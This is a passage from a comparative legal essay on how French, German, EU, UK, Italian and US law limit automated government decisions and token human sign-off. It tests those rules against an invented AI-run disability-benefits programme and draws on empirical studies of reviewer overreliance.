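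This was a delegation argument, though it concerned the government's power to make rules rather than the police. The Conseil constitutionnel rejected it in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*. The algorithm could assess a person's situation only by rules and criteria that the data controller, here the public authority, had defined in advance, and the authority still had to apply existing law. The Council concluded that the government had not abandoned any rule-making power.

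The well-known limit on self-revising algorithms comes from a different part of the decision. The statute required the controller to keep control of the algorithm and of changes to it, so that it could explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm had been applied. The Council inferred that an algorithm able to revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and validation may not be the sole basis of an individual decision. It based this limit on control and explanation and did not derive it from the police cases. But if a controller had never defined the criteria, the Council's answer to the senators' delegation argument would no longer hold, and that argument might succeed.

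The Council found other safeguards in the legislation. The person affected can appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal solely by algorithm. *France* (Lanna, 2026) also lists a ban on using sensitive data. If a protected secret prevents the authority from disclosing how the algorithm works, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis of the decision. Under that rule, an authority in Houston's position could not have based a decision solely on a secret formula.

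A language model could comply with the ban on self-revision, because most models do not change during use and an agency could test and approve each update from the vendor. The duty to explain is a bigger obstacle. An agency that gave a model the disability rules and used it to weigh Eldridge's medical reports would have defined some of the criteria in advance, but it might not be able to explain in detail how the model chose between two doctors' reports.

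### Later French rulings

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) describes a case about the algorithms that French universities use to sort applications. The Council read the legislation as requiring a committee, and then the head of the institution, to assess each applicant's merits, so a university could not rely on an algorithm alone. It also required universities to publish their criteria after the admissions round and state how far they had used algorithms.

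The law for the 2024 Paris Olympics allowed software to scan camera images for events such as abandoned bags. Lanna reports that four private companies designed the systems. The 2011 ruling did not prevent their involvement, because public officials still watched the streets and decided how to respond to an alert. The Council upheld the scheme in 2023, partly because the law kept the development and use of the software under human control and did not allow an alert alone to justify a decision against anyone. The Conseil constitutionnel's file for the case collects its earlier decisions on drones and algorithms. In April 2025 the Council struck down an extension of the experiment, but only because legislators had attached it to an unrelated bill. The 2018 principle remains in place, and AI Justice Atlas (2026) summarises it as allowing binding decisions to rely on automated processing if there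 are sufficient protections.

People seldom use these protections. The Defender of Rights (2025), France's public ombudsman, has received few complaints about algorithms in public services. Complainants usually object to the result, because they cannot see that the process was automated or that it may have been biased.

### Where a rule ends and discretion begins

All these laws depend on separating decisions that rules can settle from decisions that need judgment, and the main criticism is that this line is unstable. Section 35a shows this most clearly because its wording is the most categorical. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer give the example of a statute that requires an authority to act if there is a "prevailing public interest". German lawyers call this a bound decision because the authority has no choice once the condition is met and a court can fully review its conclusion. But someone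 has to weigh competing interests to decide whether the condition is met. The text of section 35a would allow legislators to automate that decision. Some scholars would read the section more strictly to exclude it, but the legislative history does not support them.

Deciding whether Eldridge can work requires judgment but not legal discretion, so a test based on legal discretion could let a machine decide the part of his case that most needs judgment.

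The test can also exclude decisions from automation that need no judgment. A statute may give an official a choice even when the facts leave only one lawful option, as the court found with the nurses at Haina. German lawyers then say that the discretion has shrunk to zero, and some think an authority may automate the decision. An authority can also bind itself by adopting internal guidelines on how it will use its discretion. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer call this a borderline case. The statute still gives the official the same discretion, but a simple program could apply the guidelines.

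Bavaria's 2022 digital law drops the distinction for the state's own authorities. It allows fully automated procedures without section 35a's limits, but requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly and to offer people non-digital advice and hearings. The laws differ in how they limit automation and in who applies those limits to a particular kind of case.

| Law | When a machine may decide alone | Who mainly judges whether a case qualifies |
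|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | A legal provision permits it and there is no discretion or margin of assessment | The legislature |
| Germany, tax and social codes | Nothing in the case calls for an official | The agency, sometimes using risk software |
| Bavaria, digital law | The authority regularly checks its algorithm | The authority |
| Finland, 2023 law | People wrote the rules in advance and nothing still needs individual consideration | The agency, in advance |
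| France, 2018 decision | The controller defined the criteria and can explain how the algorithm applied them | The controller |

The disagreement about where to draw the line matters more as AI improves. One reason for keeping machines away from discretion was that they could only follow fixed steps, and Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer note that German authorities still mostly use programs of that kind. Language models can apply a vague phrase to mixed evidence, so that reason is weaker than it was in 2017. The German tax and social codes can adapt without an amendment, because fewer cases may call for an official as systems improve. Section 35a would have to be amended, because a decision involves discretion however well a machine would exercise it, and this makes it the more durable reservation rule. Its supporters therefore need a reason other than the limits of computers, such as the 2012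 court's concern with who appointed the person making the choice.

Agencies can also influence where the line falls by replacing discretion with fixed rules, as Australia's new disability law permits. Officials exercise judgment when they write such rules, and must do so openly if the rules are public. But they exercise it before they have seen Eldridge's file, and an official who later notices something unusual in it may no longer be allowed to treat him differently.

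## The EU credit-scoring case and human involvement in automated decisions

The German, Finnish and French laws on automated decisions operate alongside Article 22 of the GDPR, which binds companies as well as public bodies. Article 22 is part of data protection law, which governs how organisations use information about people, not who may hold public power. But European courts and regulators have used the article to directly address nominal human sign-off on automated decisions.

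### What Article 22 restricts

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping a disability benefit has legal effects, so it qualifies. A tool like SweetREX would normally fall outside the article, because choosing the content of a regulation is not a decision about a particular person.

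There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. A decision that uses health data or other sensitive information also requires either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European agency that automated Eldridge's case would have to meet this requirement, because his file consists largely of medical reports.

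A parliament can therefore authorise a machine to decide, which makes Article 22 a weaker reservation rule than it first appears. The word "solely" creates another gap. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note by a British barristers' chambers, says the word has long been a concern. If any human signature were enough to exempt a decision, an agency could avoid the article by paying someone to approve the computer's output.

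### The refused loan

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on the meaning of EU law, first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* in December 2023. The case is usually called the SCHUFA case, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan and sells the score to lenders.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated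 decision.

The CJEU held that establishing a credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 where the score plays "a determining role" in the outcome. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. It applied "solely" to SCHUFA's production of the score, which was automated, and not to a bank's handling of the application. On the score's effects, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

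Under the ruling, the computer that produced the score makes the legal decision, rather than the bank employee who refuses the loan. The CJEU thought that any narrower reading would leave OQ without an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give her one because it generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU also read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody objects. SCHUFA therefore needed to qualify for one of the article's exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

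### An official who nearly always agrees

Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score a company's model gives a disability file could itself count as the decision if officials stop the benefit in almost every case where the score is low, even though an official signs each letter. In *Consumers' Research*, by contrast, the US Supreme Court held that an agency's approval counts "regardless of how freely given".

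Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the CJEU as holding that human involvement made no difference, because the banks followed the scores almost every time. That goes slightly further than the judgment, since the CJEU did not examine what bank staff did with each application. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' behaviour. The same score might therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and the agency that calculated it may not know which.

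A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, as it was in the FCC's case. Careful officials would agree more often with a more accurate model, and it would be odd if that turned their review into an automated decision. A court could avoid this result by asking whether the score determined the outcome or the official would have reached it independently. But counting agreements is more practical for claimants, because the rate can be found in an agency's records, while an official's attention is very hard to prove.

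The ruling is less certain to apply if the agency runs the model itself. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection because three parties were involved, whereas an agency with its own model cannot say that someone else holds the explanation. A court might then treat the official's approval as the decision and ask whether the official had really considered the case. A claimant would answer that the CJEU had classed the score as a decision before it discussed the gap, and used the gap only to confirm that reading.

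Even if Eldridge won this argument, the agency could still automate the decision under a statute that authorised it and provided safeguards. At a minimum, he would have the right to obtain human intervention, give his view and challenge the result. If he asked, a person would look at his case, possibly after his payments had stopped.

### The right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the CJEU held that people subject to an automated decision are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation would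 not.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot automatically put secrecy first. Such a rule would have helped the Houston teachers.

An agency using a language model could partly meet this duty by rerunning Eldridge's file with one medical finding changed. Identifying the principles the model "actually applied" would be harder, because the model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

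This right to an explanation of a model's logic is linked to automated decisions as Article 22 defines them. If an official genuinely decides Eldridge's case with a model's advice, Eldridge may lose this right, though administrative law may still entitle him to the official's reasons. Under the GDPR, human involvement and an explanation of the model are therefore partly alternatives.

### Italy's teachers and the holder of the power

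Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, came closer to a reservation rule for public authorities. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a computer program to assign teachers to posts across the country. Some teachers complained that it had sent them hundreds of kilometres from home, to areas they had never requested, while colleagues with weaker claims got the posts they wanted.

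In rulings in April and December 2019, the Council of State accepted that authorities could use algorithms but required them to make the rules intelligible and open to review by a judge. In December it added that an algorithm may not be the only basis of a decision. A person must contribute to the decision and be able to check, validate or reject the algorithm's result. The judges based this on Article 22 and also cited the *Loomis* sentencing case from Wisconsin.

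The judges also connected the requirement to public power. The decision must be attributable to the body that holds the power, and that body must be able to check whether the algorithm's choices are logical and lawful. The *U.S. Telecom* ruling puts a similar limit on American agencies that take outside advice. Unlike Germany's section 35a, the December rulings allowed algorithms in decisions that involve discretion, and the judges relied on human control to make this wider use acceptable.

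The word "capable" leaves some doubt about whether nominal sign-off is enough, since an official may be able to reject a result but never try. Italy's 2025 AI law is firmer about responsibility, allowing public authorities to use AI to support their decisions but leaving a person solely responsible for them.

### When human involvement is meaningful

EU data protection regulators addressed token human review before the SCHUFA ruling. Their joint guidelines on automated decisions, revised in 2018, say an organisation cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's output without any real influence on the result does not meet this standard.

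Each condition rules out a different kind of nominal review. Idaho's hearing officers could not change a care budget, so they lacked authority. An official who did not understand disability assessment would lack competence. An official who saw Eldridge's score but not his medical reports would not have considered the relevant data. Someone who approved four hundred terminations in an afternoon might have the authority and competence but could hardly have considered all the evidence.

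In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied Article 22 to Uber, which had removed drivers from its app over alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court held that Uber had not shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic. The GDPR requires an organisation to be able to show that it complies, whereas American courts start with a presumption in the official's favour. That difference could matter more to someone in Eldridge's position than the exact definition of meaningful review.

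Evidence from Britain suggests that organisations often misjudge how automated their own decisions are. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about automated recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Inside Privacy, many described their tools as supporting decisions, but the ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement. Chambers quotes the ICO's finding that many such employers were "likely relying on solely automated decisions". This was a small group of private employers, so the findings do not show how often benefits agencies make the same mistake.

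### The UK reverses the starting point

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of that version with new provisions, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. An organisation may now generally let a computer make a significant decision alone, even if the decision fits none of the three old exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask.

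The older approach still applies to decisions that use sensitive data, which require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest together with a contractual need or legal authority. A disability decision based on medical reports would be one such decision. The clause in the Social Security Act 1998 that lets a computer make benefit decisions could supply the legal authority, but the department would also have to show a substantial public interest.

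The act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics, produced the decision. Like the SCHUFA ruling, which British courts may consider but need not follow, the test takes account of a score's influence on the decision. But the act makes profiling only one factor and does not say that an influential score is itself the decision.

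Ministers can also make regulations, with the approval of both houses of Parliament, listing cases in which human involvement is or is not to be treated as meaningful. A future government could use this power to require time with the file and access to the evidence. It could also try to declare a brief approval sufficient. That would work much like a deeming clause, which treats a computer's decision as an official's, except that the law would be treating the official as having thought about the decision.

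The act already uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A decision would apparently fall outside that definition if an official had the opportunity but never used it.

The ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May on draft guidance about the new rules. The law firm Wiggin reports that the draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, which might help claimants argue that an intermediate score counts as one. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) acknowledges evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

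### The EU's unfinished amendment

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new text would list the conditions under which organisations may make automated decisions, replacing people's right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

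The change in wording might matter less than it seems, because the proposal allowed automation "only where" one of the existing exceptions applied. The more practical change would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then more easily defend automatic loan decisions, since it would not have to show that human staff were unable to do the work.

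National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. By 22 June, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) again included changes to the article. That draft appears to word the article as a right again while keeping the looser approach to contracts. Under the draft, a company choosing between equally effective automated methods should also use the less intrusive one.

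Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that, after the June draft, ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, and its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments. The two institutions must agree on a text before the law changes, so the existing Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling still apply.

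The contract change would make little difference to a European benefits claimant in Eldridge's position. A benefits agency would normally rely on a statute that authorises automation, and the June draft keeps the exception for such statutes, along with its requirement of safeguards.

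## The rules compared on one AI-run benefits programme

In an invented programme, a federal agency pays disability benefits under a statute that gives a commissioner the power to end them. Each month an AI system that the agency built and runs reads the files due for review and prepares 10,000 terminations, each with a letter and two pages of reasons. One officer, to whom the commissioner has properly delegated the power, has 160 working hours to approve them all, or 57.6 seconds a file. Payments stop when the officer approves a termination, and recipients can appeal afterwards.

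Some real reviews have been faster than that. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had used software to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. At 1.2 seconds per case, the officer would finish the month's work in three hours and twenty minutes.

Four variations each change one feature of the programme:

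- The agency employs twenty officers, who have 19.2 minutes for each file.
- A private vendor runs the system under contract and sends proposed decisions to the one officer.
- The system's letter stops payments at once, and the officer reviews the file later.
- Congress passes a deeming clause that treats the system's output as the commissioner's decision.

### The results

The entries below are predictions, since no court has ruled on such a programme. "Lawful" means only that the particular test raises no serious obstacle.

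| American test | One officer | Twenty officers | Vendor-run system | Payments stop before review | Deeming clause | Who could sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on inherently governmental functions | Lawful: no contract for services | Lawful: no contract for services | Unlawful: the vendor's work pre-empts the officer's decision | Unsettled: no contract, but no employee performs the function either | Lawful: Congress has provided otherwise | A rival bidder, but not a claimant |
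| Private nondelegation doctrine (*Consumers' Research*) | Lawful: no private body has power | Lawful: no private body has power | Lawful: nothing takes effect until the officer approves | Lawful, but unsettled if a vendor also ran the system | Lawful: no private body has power | A claimant |
| Power of the named official (*Morgan*, *U.S. Telecom*, the humanities grants ruling) | Unsettled: the officer willingly approves unread files | Lawful: officers can consider the evidence | Unsettled: approval may be a rubber stamp | Unsettled: no official has acted when payments stop | Lawful: Congress has authorised the computer | A claimant |
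| Due process (*Eldridge*) | Unsettled: depends on accuracy, notice and appeals | Lawful, if notice and appeals are fair | Unsettled: secrecy may prevent a challenge | Unlawful, if no notice comes first | Unsettled: a statute cannot waive due process | A claimant |

The next table assumes that a public agency in each place runs the same programme.

| Test elsewhere | One officer | Twenty officers | Vendor-run system | Payments stop before review | Deeming clause | Who could sue |
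|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Unlawful without an authorising statute: the review is a token | Unsettled: the review is real, but officers may almost always agree | Unlawful without an authorising statute: the vendor's output may be the decision | Unlawful without an authorising statute: no human takes part | Lawful, with suitable safeguards | A claimant, who can also complain to a regulator |
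| *Pintarich* (Australia) | Unsettled: approving a batch may count as reaching a conclusion | Lawful: officers reach their own conclusions | Unsettled: approving a batch may count | Unlawful: probably no decision exists | Lawful: the statute supplies the decision | A claimant |
| *Cohen* (Israel) | Unlawful: nobody checks the outcome and reasons | Lawful, if officers check both | Unlawful: nobody checks the outcome and reasons | Unlawful: nobody checks in time | Unsettled: the court left full automation open | A claimant |
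| Finland's Constitution and 2023 law | Unsettled: a signature may take the case outside the 2023 law | Lawful: people decide | Unsettled: the transfer may need an act of Parliament | Unlawful: people did not write the model's rules | Unsettled: a committee rejected similar liability in 2019 | A claimant, who can also seek the official's punishment |

Twenty officers who read the files would satisfy every test except Article 22, because in SCHUFA the court looked at how often people followed a score. None of the tests sets a minimum time for review, so the agency could not use them to determine whether ten officers would be enough.

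An American claimant could not be certain of winning a challenge to the one-officer version. The vendor-run version clearly fails only one American test, the contracting rule, which a claimant cannot enforce. The Israeli ruling and Article 22 are stricter about token review, although a European parliament could authorise the programme by statute.

The tests differ partly because they concern different things. *Consumers' Research* is about whether the agency can refuse, *Morgan* and *Cohen* are about whether someone has examined the matter, and due process is largely about accuracy and the chance to correct mistakes.

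The rules also differ on the burden of proof. In an American court, the claimant must prove that the officer did not consider the 10,000 files, while under the GDPR the agency must prove that the officer did. If the claimant could obtain the agency's log, its record of one approval every 57.6 seconds would be strong evidence for the claimant under either rule.

### Whether reviewers catch errors

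Giving officers more time helps claimants only if the officers notice mistakes. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that prescribed human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight the policies required, and that the policies made faulty systems seem safe. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence, before adopting an algorithm, that their planned oversight would work, and to submit that evidence to public review.

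Later evidence mostly supports his pessimism. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone. The combination helped where people alone were better than the AI at the task.

In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment on oversight in which about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

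Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found something similar that year in an experiment on how a simulated AI's recommendations affected 528 people's choices among job applicants. Without recommendations, or with ones that favoured no race, people chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one race, people followed them up to 90% of the time.

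Experienced staff have sometimes done better. In 2020 Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a period when a technical fault caused Allegheny County's child welfare tool to show some wrong scores. Call workers were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overriding the tool could require a supervisor's approval. They could spot an odd score by comparing it with the caller's account and the family's records.

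A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, also suggests that a human decision-maker can do better than an algorithm's recommendations alone. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported in 2025 on 1,891 cases in which a judge either saw or did not see a risk assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing the assessment did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, but following its recommendations automatically would generally have produced worse ones.

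These studies don't show how well a benefits officer would review a modern language model's decisions. The Wisconsin tool produced a simple score, while the system in the invented programme writes two pages of plausible reasons. Its mistakes may also be rarer, which would make them harder to catch. In a 2005 experiment on visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. An officer who has approved two hundred correct terminations in a row is poorly prepared to notice the next wrong one.

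### M-25-21 and the meaning of "principal basis"

OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, is the main American policy that would apply to the invented programme. It presumes AI is high-impact when it serves as a principal basis for deciding whether someone remains eligible for an ongoing benefit. The agency must test the system before using it, write an impact assessment, have someone outside the project review the assessment, and monitor the results. It must also train the system's operators, provide suitable human oversight, and offer people a timely human review and an appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until April 2026 to document all this, and must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply.

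An agency could apparently meet these requirements and still let the system end benefits first and offer human review later. The memorandum's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow human-written rules. That would probably exclude Michigan's fraud program and Australia's Robodebt, which did great harm with simple arithmetic. The memorandum also excludes AI used in national security systems, according to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, 2025).

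The fullest official explanation of "principal basis" is in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, issued on 27 August 2026 by the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment. It advises agencies to ask what justifies a decision in practice. The AI's output is generally not a principal basis if an official studies the applicant's documents and reaches an independent conclusion. It is a principal basis if officials "ratify AI outputs" without independently reviewing the record, despite the "nominal review step", or if an official rejects an applicant for reasons that merely restate the AI's.

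Under that reading, the one-officer programme is plainly high-impact. OPM's memo covers only hiring, gives OPM's views rather than OMB's official determinations, and creates no rights enforceable in court. Still, it rejects nominal sign-off much more clearly than anything in *Consumers' Research* does.

OPM wrote the memo to encourage agencies to use more AI. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend which to hire without having to meet the minimum safeguards. Similarly, if the benefits agency hired nineteen more officers and documented that they reviewed each record independently, it could treat its system as no longer high-impact and skip the required testing. But the experiments on oversight suggest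 that even attentive reviewers need a well-tested system, so human review is a poor reason to drop the tests.

### New York's vanished requirement

New York briefly had a statute that came closer to a reservation rule. The New York State Senate's *legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2023) barred state agencies from using automated systems to deliver public benefits, or in ways that materially affected people's rights or welfare, without "continued and operational meaningful human review". It covered software that only supported a decision as well as software that applied fixed rules. Both houses passed it in June 2024, and the governor signed it on 21 December, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 7543*.

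The requirement was due to take effect a year later but never did. Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended* reports that an amendment signed on 14 February 2025 removed both human review and impact assessments. It instead required agencies to list the automated tools they used for employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of AI systems. Legislators then passed a new bill on impact assessments and disclosure, which became law on 19 December 2025, as LegiScan's *NY S07599* records. The New York State Senate (2026) later passed an amendment repealing the main article that the December law had added, and the governor signed it on 13 February 2026, according to BillTrack50's *NY S08831*.

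Even in its original form, the act might have permitted the one-officer programme. It defined meaningful review as review by people who understood the system and its risks, were trained in it, and had authority to change the result. The definition did not mention time or access to the evidence, so the officer could meet it with 57.6 seconds per file.

The surviving provision protects jobs. Under the text that the New York State Senate (2025) adopted, agencies may not use AI to transfer "existing duties and functions currently performed by employees" to it. The 2026 amendment extended similar protection to local governments, school districts and public universities. If state employees now decide whether to end a benefit, an agency could not simply hand that work to a model. This is a kind of reservation rule, but it protects a clerk's routine filing as much as a decision about someone's income.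 A union would be more likely than a claimant to invoke it, and an agency that kept one employee to sign the letters could argue that it had transferred nothing. The state-level ban expires on 1 July 2028.

### Human action in a nuclear launch

Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, as given in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, also states Congress's policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions to use nuclear weapons. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links this policy to an understanding that Joe Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, reached in Lima in November 2024.

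Section 1638 is a statement of policy. It describes what AI "should not" do, but contains no penalty, procedure or right to sue. Its wording is also narrower than that of the earlier 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, in which the Defense Department promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to both "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Section 1638 mentions only their execution.

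The difference matters because the policy allows AI in early warning. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, published by Encode, a campaign group that helped develop the provision, presents this as a strength because people keep the final authorisation. But if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and the president had only minutes to respond, every officer involved could take the required positive action on false information. A human turns the key, just as a human clicks "approve" on a benefit termination, but neither act shows that the person had a fair chance to question what the machine reported.

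Congress is still considering broader military rules. A Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### What a reservation rule would have to specify

A rule for the invented programme should name the functions it reserves for humans, such as refusing, reducing or ending a disability benefit on medical grounds. If the rule referred only to discretion in general, someone could argue that whether a person can work is a question of fact and so not covered. Naming the functions also lets the legislature leave out mechanical decisions, such as stopping a payment at a fixed age.

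The definition of covered systems can then be broad. It should include software the agency builds or buys, whether it uses fixed rules or machine learning, and whether it makes recommendations or final decisions. This breadth would be burdensome if it applied to everything an agency does, but it would apply only to the named functions.

The most important term to define is "deciding." OPM's approach is a good start because it focuses on what actually justified the result. An officer would count as deciding a case only after examining the underlying medical evidence and reaching a conclusion they could defend from it without relying on the system's reasons. Rejecting a recommendation should also take no more effort than accepting it.

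A minimum review time is harder to legislate because a fixed figure, such as twenty minutes, would be too long for some files and too short for others. Officers could also leave a file open on the screen without reading it. The agency could instead have staff decide a random sample of files without the system and record how long they take. If the average were 45 minutes, one officer could decide about 213 files a month, and 10,000 files would need 47 officers. The agency could go below that figure only if it showed that officers given less time still caught errors.

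It could test this by adding files that contain known mistakes. Airport security already does something similar, using software that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans. The officer should also see the medical reports before the recommendation. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that design features that made people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although people liked those features less.

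Exceptions to a reservation rule need their own limits. OMB lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a safeguard for a particular system if complying would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must put the reasons in writing, renew the waiver every year, report it to OMB and publish a summary. The Department of Homeland Security's new directive, in force since September 2026, is looser. FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) reports that the department's chief AI officer may waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology points out that it needs no independent review or public notice and has no expiry date. If a reservation rule had an exception like that, one official could set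 the rule aside indefinitely.

The simplest enforcement remedy is to continue payments until an officer has made a valid decision. Claimants would need a right to see the log for their own file, showing what the officer opened and for how long, and the agency should have to prove that the review took place. Many claimants will never sue, so an auditor should also have access to the whole programme's logs and the results of the tests with planted errors.

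### When every step keeps a signature

An agency that went from 47 officers to one would probably do so in stages. Suppose the invented agency starts with 47 officers who work without AI. It then introduces a system that summarises the medical reports, and needs only 30 officers. Later the system drafts the decisions, and 20 officers check the drafts, spending 19.2 minutes on each. After two years they agree with 98% of the drafts, so a manager asks them to explain their disagreements and does not replace those who leave. When five officers are left, they have 4.8 minutes for each file, and eventually only one officer remains.

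An authorised official signs every termination, and every reduction is reasonable given that year's figures. A court reviewing one case at a time would see a file much like the previous year's. People who write about gradual loss of control worry about this pattern of small delegations that are each reasonable on their own. Of the American tests in the table, only *Morgan* and related cases might detect it, and they don't define the point at which an official is no longer considering a file but only approving it.

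New York's surviving law would not necessarily stop a gradual transfer of duties either, because it protects the duties that employees "currently" perform. If that baseline is reset each year, a series of small transfers would never count as a large one.

A reservation rule can guard against this by keeping the baseline fixed. It would base the time officers need on a sample of cases decided without AI, so a faster system would not reduce the time standard. The agency would also have to report the total change since the programme began. Any exception would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

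This works only while some officers can still decide a case without AI. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors at four Polish centres found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before the centres introduced AI to help detect growths, and in 22.4% afterwards when the doctors worked without it. The study was observational, so other changes might explain some of the fall. If benefits officers lost skill in the same way, the agency's unaided sample would become a worse standard every year. The agency could reduce that risk by having staff decide 5% of files without AI. At 45 minutes each, those 500 files would take 375 hours, the work of between two and three officers.

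A legislature can repeal any ordinary statute, as New York's did when it removed the review requirement before any agency had to comply with it. Even a carefully drafted rule against erosion would therefore depend on continuing political support. Constitutional limits such as Finland's are more durable, but they leave many details of human review to ordinary law.

### What the rule would cost

Suppose an officer costs the agency $120,000 a year. Employing 46 more would cost about $5.5 million, or $46 for each of the year's 120,000 files. That is little compared with a benefit of, say, $1,500 a month.

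Whether the review is worth its cost depends on how often the system errs and how well officers correct it. Assume that 3% of the proposed terminations are wrong, that officers catch 40% of those, and that they mistakenly reject 2% of the correct ones. Each month they would prevent 120 people from wrongly losing their benefit and keep paying 194 people who no longer qualify. If a wrongful termination counts as five times as bad as a wrongful payment, in a formula like Coglianese and Lehr's, the review does more good than harm. If the system's error rate fell to 0.5%, officers would protect only 20 people a month and wrongly keep paying 199, so the review would do more harm than good by the same measure. The break-even point is an error rate of about 1%.

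These figures are invented, and real officers might do better or worse. But below the break-even point, anyone who still wanted the 47 officers would have to argue that accountability, or keeping the ability to do the work, is worth some extra errors.

Delay also costs money, and the rule determines who pays. If the agency had only twenty officers and each file took 45 minutes, more than 5,700 files would be left over every month. Payments would continue in the meantime, so each month's delay to that many files would cost about $8 million. The 27 additional officers needed would cost $270,000 a month, which gives the agency a strong reason to hire them. It might instead recover the extra payments from recipients later, so the rule should also specify whether that is allowed.

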